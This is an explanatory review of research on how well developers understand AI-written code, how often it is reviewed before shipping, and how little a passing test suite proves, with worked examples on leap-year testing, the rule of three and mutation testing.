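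In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used a larger system and examined what happened when students could no longer use AI. They asked 21 students to add user registration to a shopping site, which meant changing at least five files. Only one of the two groups could use ChatGPT. Both groups then built a similar login feature without AI or the web. After each task, the students drew a diagram of the system and answered questions about the code.

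Oertel and colleagues report no major difference in comprehension between the groups. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hid three kinds of developer. The first understood the changes and made them themselves, while the second understood the plan but relied on AI to carry it out. The third, whom they call "AI-steered", finished quickly with AI but understood little and struggled without it. The researchers derived these types partly from the students' results, so the types would be expected to differ in comprehension. Still, the analysis shows how a group with a normal average can include people who could not maintain the code they had just submitted.

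### Coding agents

All of these participants used chat assistants or code suggestions and had to fit the code into the program themselves, whereas an agent also does that step. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared the two ways of working by having 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

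Participants who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the code quoted in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
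| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second type of question, so people who had used the agent could barely recognise their own programs. Those questions partly test memory, and a developer can understand code without remembering its wording. The 23-point gap on questions about what the code was for is more serious. There was practically no gap on the last type, which asked people to predict the effect of a change, although this is close to what a maintainer needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people can follow how a website behaves without knowing its code.

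The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own games, for example by adding a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, two opposite effects of similar size explain this result. The agent's users started with better code, which helped them, but understood it less, which held them back. The model relies on correlations, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

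Using the agent also hid differences in skill from a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished work. Among students who used it, those who knew little about web development submitted programs about as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their own programs less well.

Students who used the agent reported weaker understanding of their code than those who used the chatbot. Across both groups, these ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.6 with the students' scores. The correlation between confidence and passing in Strickroth's programming course was much weaker, at 0.26, though the two studies asked about different things. Some of the first correlation probably comes from the difference between the groups, so the ratings may be less useful for comparing two people who both used an agent.

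### Less secure code and more confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) is often cited as evidence that AI makes programmers overconfident. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code overall than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

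Other studies from the same period found a smaller security risk or none. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory mistakes can easily create security holes. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan studied 25 participants. Those with access to Copilot wrote more secure solutions to a harder problem, but access made no difference on an easier one.

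The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is today. The misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found is still interesting because it seems to conflict with the later experiments, in which people who relied more on AI reported understanding or learning less. One possible reason is that participants were asked different questions. Developers can feel that they did not think much about a program, but insecure encryption usually runs as well as secure encryption, so nothing prompts them to doubt its security.

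### Feeling faster

Developers have also badly misjudged how AI affects their speed. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

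The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI and that newly recruited ones were 4% faster, although both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR said these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without it.

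The 2025 trial remains good evidence about self-reports, since experienced developers misjudged even whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done. It did not test whether they could tell correct code from incorrect code, or how well they understood the code. Speed may also be unusually hard to judge, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI.

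### When a self-rating is worth having

Self-ratings seem to be informative when people have some direct experience to base them on. Someone who has just produced a program knows whether they struggled with it, remember its details or pasted it in unread. These clues are related to comprehension, which may be why self-ratings partly tracked performance in the two experiments on people's own code. The clues are much less help in detecting a security hole that causes no visible failure, or in judging a comparison that the developer never sees.

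Even where ratings track performance, they are better for comparing programs or people than for deciding whether someone understands the code well enough. None of these experiments asked participants for a probability that could later be checked, so none measured calibration in the strict sense. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, all 33 participants rated their understanding of the program they wrote alone at 4 or 5, and 27 did so for the program they wrote with AI. Yet they missed about one in nine of the errors planted in the program they wrote alone and about one in five in the assisted one. A team can't use a rating that nearly everyone gives to decide which code is safe to leave alone. A low rating is rarer and is probably a good reason to have someone look at the code again.

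People who know they have a gap in understanding may not close it. Balepur and colleagues' students still preferred the agent, although they recognised that they understood their code less well with it. Working developers also report such gaps. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

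## How often is AI-written code understood and reviewed before it ships?

People review most AI-written code before it ships, though many reviewers say they understand the purpose of a change but not every detail. The evidence that code is reviewed comes from surveys and the public records of open-source projects. The evidence about understanding comes almost entirely from surveys, because project records show who approved a change but not what that person understood. The records also show that reviewers now write fewer than half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024.

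### What developers report

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of these, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If respondents could choose only one answer, at most 31% claimed a fuller understanding than either group. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

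Someone who understands the intent of the library's late-fee function knows that it should charge 25 cents a day, up to $10. They could still miss the bug in the function's details, which paid a dollar to a reader who returned a book early.

The survey answers are self-assessments, and some respondents were managers describing other people's work. Oertel and colleagues' experiment showed that people can rate their understanding highly and still miss errors, so the share of reviewers who understand AI-written code well may be lower than the survey suggests.

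Many reviewers also seem to lack the knowledge to decide where to look. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer attention. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Although 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, this does not reveal problems the tool missed.

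An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations require people to review all AI-generated code.

### "Fully trust" and "always check"

Two other survey figures circulate widely: 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code, and only 48% always check it. Both come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. It asked how far they agreed with a list of statements, including these:

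- "I trust that AI code is functionally correct"
- "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it"

Only 4% completely agreed with the first statement. The 96% figure covers everyone else, including people who somewhat agreed. For the second, 48% completely agreed and another 27% appear to have somewhat agreed, a natural answer for a developer who checks nine changes out of ten. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* misread this result when it reported that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

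Sonar also asked about an earlier stage than LeadDev did. Developers usually commit code, which records it in the project's history, before opening a pull request. A colleague may still review the change before anyone merges it, so Sonar's 48% and LeadDev's 82% can both be right.

Wording matters just as much for trust. ADTmag (2026) reports that 33% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey trusted the accuracy of AI tools, including 3% who highly trusted it, while 46% distrusted it. The 3% is close to Sonar's 4%. Citing only the 3% would make developers sound almost unanimously distrustful, when a third trust the tools to some degree.

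Most of these surveys have sponsors that sell products meant to solve the problems the surveys found. CodeRabbit, which sponsored LeadDev's survey, sells AI code review. Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code, and says SonarQube users are 44% less likely than other developers to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Undo, a debugging company, commissioned a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that survey's conclusion that agents have moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. The respondents may have answered honestly, but the sponsors had a reason to ask about these problems and to publicise the most worrying figures.

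### A survey without a vendor

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Saskatchewan analysed survey answers from 239 people with experience of code review, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Seventy-eight percent said they had more to review after such pull requests became common in their projects.

Rahman and colleagues also asked how likely reviewers were to accept a change without requesting further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight types of change.

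| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 52% | 20% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The drop was largest for refactoring, where a reviewer has to believe that the code's behavior hasn't changed. For new features and security, most reviewers wanted an explanation whether a person or AI had written the code. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about *human* explanation, which may have prompted people to ask for more.

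Before starting a review, two thirds of reviewers wanted AI-written changes to pass automated checks, and 57% wanted a clear description of the change or its intent. Vague, generic descriptions made 65% likely to postpone or skip a review. Only 19% said they used the same criteria for starting a review regardless of the author.

Rahman and colleagues recruited mainly by emailing developers whose addresses they found through public projects, and people with strong feelings about AI-written pull requests may have been more willing to reply. The survey also relied on reviewers' accounts of their own behaviour, which are easier to check in open source than inside companies.

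### How researchers recognise AI-written changes

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories (project archives) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common. To identify AI-written pull requests, they looked for three kinds of trace:

- notes in the project's history, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or an agent's email address listed as co-author
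- pull requests opened by an agent's own account
- names that agents give to the branch (the separate line of work that holds a change), such as those starting with `codex/`

Traces of AI tools appeared in 17% of the pull requests from spring 2026. This is a minimum because some tools, including the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs in a terminal, leave no trace by default. Others leave traces that disappear when a project combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Developers can also paste in code from a chatbot without leaving a trace.

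False positives seem to matter less. The researchers checked samples of pull requests that they had identified only by branch name. They confirmed that an agent was involved in at least 95% of those with branch names starting with `codex/` or `copilot/`, but in fewer than half of those starting with `cursor/` or `claude/`. Leaving out the doubtful cases barely changed the total.

So the changes without detected AI include both human-written code and AI-written code that left no trace. Comparing them with the changes where AI was detected probably understates the difference between human-written and AI-written code.

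### Review rates in AI projects

For each merged pull request, Bodkin and colleagues checked whether anyone other than the author had submitted a formal review, excluding accounts they recognised as bots. They also counted people's comments on particular lines. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their monthly totals.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Average lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
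| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detected AI, early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 | 366 | 1.4 |
| No detected AI, June 2026 | 79% | 1.8 | 603 | 1.1 |
| Detected AI, June 2026 | 71% | 1.4 | 772 | 1.1 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 | 732 | 0.6 |

Over the nine months from October 2025, the review rate for changes with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for changes without it. These rates count every pull request equally, so projects that merge more changes have more influence. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, both rates in June were 78%. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many AI-written changes per contributor. It doesn't show that a typical reviewer is more likely to skip a change because an AI wrote it.

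The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" but chose them by volume alone, without checking whether the accounts used AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%.

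Across all groups, the share of merged changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in spring 2026. But in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the share was 76% at the start and 78% at the end, so the overall fall comes from projects that were new or less active. Established projects merged about a quarter of their changes without a recorded human review before agents arrived, and still did in spring 2026.

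Even in the established projects, comments per line fell to about half the earlier level for changes without detected AI and to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. The table points to a more specific explanation, at least for the changes without detected AI. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, but the average change grew by almost two thirds, so the drop in comments per line came more from larger changes than from fewer comments.

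Fewer review comments per line could also have harmless causes. AI tools may now catch small problems before a person reviews the code, and longer changes may contain more routine code that needs no comment. The line counts also include generated files, which people rarely read closely.

### What a recorded review can hide

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower review rates. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation.

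The 61% seems to reflect the kinds of project in which agents were working more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. They found that in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of those by people. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

The low level of human participation partly reflects how Duma and colleagues define a review. If a maintainer reads a change and approves it without writing anything, they count it as unreviewed because their data doesn't show whether anyone read it. Bodkin and colleagues count any formal review by a person. If they had required a written comment on a line of code, they would have counted only 20% to 26% of merged changes as reviewed, excluding high-volume accounts, which is close to Duma and colleagues' 30%.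 Both studies suggest that most changes pass without a person writing anything about the code.

Another difference is that Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged changes. Duma and colleagues do not report separating merged changes from rejected or abandoned ones, which may never have needed a full review.

Even a written comment may involve little evaluation. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in the shared repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% for human-written pull requests. The researchers put brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism, because their annotators often disagreed about how to separate the two.

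The records can also omit scrutiny that took place. A developer who directs an agent may read all of its code before opening the pull request, but the records won't show it. A reviewer who understands a change and finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment on it.

### Comparing the surveys with the records

Survey and repository data are compatible on whether people review AI-written code at all. Most of LeadDev's survey respondents said that people review most or all AI-written code. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed 71% of the detected AI-written changes merged in June 2026. The comparison is loose because the survey measures shares of respondents rather than changes, and mostly covers companies, whose repositories are private.

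The claim that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code has less support. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they demand more explanation for it. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But in Duma and colleagues' data, people took part equally often in reviewing both kinds of pull request, and Bodkin and colleagues' reviewers left about the same number of comments on each.

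Reviewers may also apply much of their strictness before the review begins, for example by ignoring or closing pull requests with vague descriptions. Those changes are never merged, so respondents could be truthful about being stricter even if the merged changes show little sign of it.

None of the repository data can be used to check the survey answers about understanding, because an approval can look the same whether the reviewer knows exactly how the change works or has only checked that the tests pass.

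### How much code can a person read?

Bodkin and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of how much code reviewers would have to read. They followed 337 regular contributors, leaving out the high-volume accounts. The median contributor submitted 6,260 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. With about 65 working days in a quarter, that is an increase from about 96 to 273 lines per working day.

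If every line needs one reader besides its author, and a team shares the reading equally, each person has to read as many lines as they submit. None of these studies timed reviewers, so the table assumes reading speeds of 200 lines an hour (18 seconds per line) and 400 lines an hour (9 seconds per line).

| | Lines a day | Time at 200 lines an hour | Time at 400 lines an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
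| Regular contributor, early 2024 | 96 | 29 min | 14 min |
| Regular contributor, spring 2026 | 273 | 1 h 22 min | 41 min |
| The 2024 contributor with eight times the output | 770 | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 56 min |
| High-volume account, spring 2026 | about 5,600 | 28 h | 14 h |

The third row applies the growth that Anthropic reports for its typical engineer. The fourth assumes that all the high-volume accounts' changes averaged 667 lines, the same as the ones people reviewed. If the unreviewed changes were shorter, the true figure is lower.

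A team of typical open-source contributors could still read everything, though it would take a good part of each day. A team whose members each submitted eight times as much would need up to half the working day. Nobody could keep up with an average high-volume account, even reading at the faster speed with no other work to do.

People who don't have this time can leave some changes unread or read all of them faster. A contributor who still spent 29 minutes a day on review in 2026 would have about six seconds for each line instead of 18. Comments per line fell by a broadly similar proportion. This is plausibly because reviewers spread about the same amount of attention over more code, but the data do not measure time.

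The times in the table are rough for other reasons too. They may be too long because Bodkin and colleagues count deleted lines and generated files, which are quick to review. But they also leave out any time a reviewer may need to study code outside the change to understand what the change will do.

Two thirds of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests had become larger, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. 38% said that review cycles had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, while 25% said they had sped up. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that nobody can read all this code line by line and still do the rest of their job, "so people skim". Gill has a commercial interest in saying this, but he also said that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

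Few organisations collect the data needed to tell whether skimming does harm. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, and 24% said theirs tracks no code review measures.

### What people at AI companies say

Some employees of the leading AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam added that researchers and engineers across the company increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on, and are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research.

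Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to use one instance of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Anthropic's account of AI in its research quotes an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The employee is describing losing track of the work, which doesn't show that they skipped reviewing it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and placed the company at step 3, "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues describe step 3 as automated development with automatic reviews, in which people intervene only for exceptions.

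These quotations come from a few people describing their own work, so they can't show how common the practice is. Bodkin and colleagues also selected them to support their case for auditing developers' comprehension. Still, the testimony is more credible because the speakers know firsthand how their companies work and are admitting something that reflects poorly on themselves or their employers.

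The testimony is also consistent with official descriptions such as Google's, which mention that engineers approve the code but not whether they read it. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The person could do all of this without understanding the code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what its agents produce.

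## How much does a passing test suite prove?

A passing test suite proves nothing about the inputs it leaves out, though it can be good evidence about them if the tests are well chosen. A report that all tests passed doesn't show how they were chosen, yet reviewers who can't read every change have to rely on it.

### Too many inputs to try

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". This is because a program usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

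A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Dijkstra gave the example of a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. It did about 16,000 multiplications a second, so trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would have taken more than 30,000 years. At a billion a second, it would take about seven months. But each extra bit of input doubles the work, and most programs take in far more than 64 bits. A box on a web form that accepts 20 lower-case letters has about a billion times as many possible inputs as the function that adds two integers.

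Dijkstra's remark is too strong for small sets of inputs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. A single 32-bit integer has 4.3 billion possible values, and the computer in the essay's example could try them all in about four seconds. The library's late-fee function has about 13 million possible pairs of dates within a decade, which a laptop could probably run in under a minute. It would be harder to supply 13 million correct fees to compare the results with.

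### A function that passes

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is also divisible by 100 and not by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. Suppose a developer remembers only the part about 4:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division. The developer tests 2023, which should give `False`, and 2024, which should give `True`. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, but it returns the wrong answer for two of the 201 years from 1900 to 2100.

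A tester who picked years from this range at random, and knew the right answer for each, would have a 2 in 201 chance of hitting the bug with any one test. The chance that *n* such tests all miss it is (199/201)ⁿ. Two random tests would catch the bug about 2% of the time, 100 would catch it 63% of the time, and about 300 would catch it 95% of the time.

That is more tests than there are years, because random picks can repeat. A tester who never picked the same year twice would need 156 tests for the same 95%, and testing all 201 years would be certain to find the bug. Someone who knew the full rule could find it with one test, by trying 1900, but a developer who has forgotten the century-year exception has no particular reason to try that year.

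### The rule of three

The same arithmetic can put a limit on how often a program fails when nobody knows what its bugs are. Suppose that it fails on a share *p* of real uses. If a tester draws *n* inputs independently from real use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next step is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n        =  0.05
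n × ln(1 - p)    =  ln 0.05  ≈  -3
n × p            ≈  3         (since ln(1 - p) ≈ -p when p is small)
p                ≈  3 / n
```

If a program passes *n* independent, randomly chosen tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 passes and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 3/*n* or higher, all *n* tests would pass at most one time in 20.

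The rule holds only if the inputs are typical of real use and each test is an independent draw, and ordinary test suites meet neither condition.

Developers choose most test inputs by hand, using a few typical values and the edge cases they can think of. Nobody knows what share of real use these represent, and a function's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. `is_leap` never fails in a program that handles only dates from 1901 to 2099, but it might fail many times a day in an archive whose clerks entered 1900 for every person with an unknown year of birth.

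The tests are also not independent. Once a leap-year function has passed a test for 2024, a test for 2028 adds very little evidence, and running the same two tests every night for a year still amounts to two tests. Developers and AI coding agents also keep changing the code until the whole suite passes. By then the tests have helped shape the program, so passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct than passing new tests would be.

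A team can't conclude from 3,000 passing tests alone that its software's failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may well be lower if the developers aimed the tests at the places where bugs were likely. It may also be much higher, and the team can't tell which from the number of passing tests.

Checking that the tests ran at all is worthwhile. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check before publication, that passed on checks it had never run, and eight other cases of treating weak evidence as support for a stronger claim. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

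### Failure rates too low to measure

The rule of three also shows the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that controls an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Engineers have required such systems to have a chance of failure as low as one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. A system that barely met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed.

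Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a test would have to run to see one failure. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A reliable estimate would take even longer, because one failure is too few. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the standard would take about 30 billion hours (3.4 million years) of testing without any failure.

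One way around this is to remove bugs one at a time, record how often the program fails after each repair, and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

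Systems that receive inputs slowly are easier to test, but few life-critical systems do. If a system received one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 months.

Software that runs on a million devices builds up 10 billion hours of operation in just over a year. But those hours come after release, so any failure is an escaped defect, and the count restarts with each new version.

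Most software doesn't need to be that reliable, and testing can support claims of lower reliability. Around 3,000 hours of realistic operation without a failure, or four months on one machine, supports a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

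### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams can seldom measure a failure rate directly, so they usually judge a test suite by other numbers, most commonly coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision. The test of 2024 executes two of the three lines inside `is_leap` and one of its two branches, so line coverage is 67% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding the test of 2023 brings both to 100%.

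Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't find a bug in code that it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is good, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault, or trigger it without checking the result. The bug in `is_leap` is a missing line, which no measure of coverage can count. Stricter measures don't help here. Multiple condition coverage requires a test of every combination of the conditions within a decision, and an aviation standard requires a closely related measure for the most critical flight software. The only decision in `is_leap` has a single condition, so the same two tests also achieve full multiple condition coverage.

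Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect an error. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. The table shows five mutants of `is_leap`.

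| Change to the function | Tests of 2023 and 2024 | Year that would expose the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | Both fail | Either |
| The last line returns `True` | 2023 fails | 2023 |
| `% 4` becomes `% 2` | Both pass | 2022 |
| `% 4` becomes `% 8` | Both pass | 2028 |
| `== 0` becomes `<= 0` | Both pass | None, since the remainder is never negative |

The last mutant is equivalent and so isn't counted, which gives the two tests a score of two out of four. This score is more informative than 100% coverage because it leads the developer to add tests of 2022 and 2028. The larger suite kills all four mutants, but `is_leap` passes it and is still wrong about 1900. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, not whether that behaviour is right.

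Equivalent mutants are also expensive, as no program can identify all of them automatically and someone has to inspect the survivors.

### Do the scores predict which bugs a suite finds?

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the study that critics of code coverage cite most often. The researchers built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, by drawing at random from the tests that the programs' developers had written. For each suite, they measured coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) and the share of mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate faults) that the tests detected.

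Across suites of all sizes, those that covered more code also tended to kill more mutants. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suites identically. But bigger suites tend to do better on both measures. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. They concluded that coverage is good for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a target.

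Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and others in disputing the method. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), they argue that comparing suites of a fixed size is unrealistic. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reach untested code, and the suite grows as a result. If coverage finds bugs partly by prompting people to write more tests, then holding the number of tests constant removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

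Chen and colleagues also found that correlation can understate how well a score predicts bug detection. In their pool of 6,068 tests for one real bug, 23 could detect it. A random tenth of the pool contains at least one of those 23 tests 91% of the time. When nearly every suite detects the bug, no score can correlate strongly with detection, and here even a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of only 0.56. This is a serious objection to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found that mutation scores hardly predicted the detection of real bugs once suite size was fixed. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted mutants killed instead of recording whether a suite found one particular bug.

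To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues simulated choosing tests for 231 real bugs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered new code or, in a second version, killed a new mutant. Both kinds of suite were better at finding the bug than random suites of the same size. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until there was no more code to cover. The best strategy was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants. However, people had already found and fixed these bugs, so the simulation had good tests to choose from. It can't show whether aiming for higher coverage would have led anyone to write those tests.

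Other studies with real bugs support a moderate view. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, mutation scores correlated moderately to strongly with finding those bugs, and more strongly than coverage did. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews later work, including a study of two large systems by Kochhar and colleagues, in which coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness for one system and strongly for the other. In a study by Chekam and colleagues, the tests found significantly more bugs only once coverage was high.

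High coverage is less informative now that AI-written tests make it easy to reach. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that almost all the suites that ran had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied widely. The correlation between line coverage and mutation score was 0.11. Suites with more lines of test code tended to have lower mutation scores.

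Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found more mixed results in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 AI models, mostly from 2025, write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods. Each method had a buggy version and a repaired one, and a test counted as finding the bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

When the models were given the repaired code, those whose tests covered more branches found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Mutation score correlated with bugs found equally strongly. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, one for each combination of model and setting. Among suites by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2. So a company might use coverage to choose between two models, but it would learn little from comparing the coverage of two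 suites by the same model.

When the models were given the buggy code instead, coverage predicted almost nothing. Mutation testing didn't help either, because it requires a suite that passes on the original program, so anyone using it would first have to discard the tests that had found the bug.

### Where the expected results come from

Every test needs an oracle, a way to judge whether the output is correct. A tester can look up whether a year is a leap year, but there may be no reference answer for a new scientific simulation. Butler and Finelli point out that judging a program's output often takes much longer than producing it. Researchers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of getting reliable expected results.

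Authors who test their own code have a particular version of this difficulty, because the expected results come from the same understanding as the code. Imagine that the developer of `is_leap` is more careful than before and decides to test a century year as well:

```python
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

The test passes, even though it uses the input that would have exposed the bug. It makes the suite worse, because if a colleague later corrects the function, the test will fail and the colleague may undo the correction in response.

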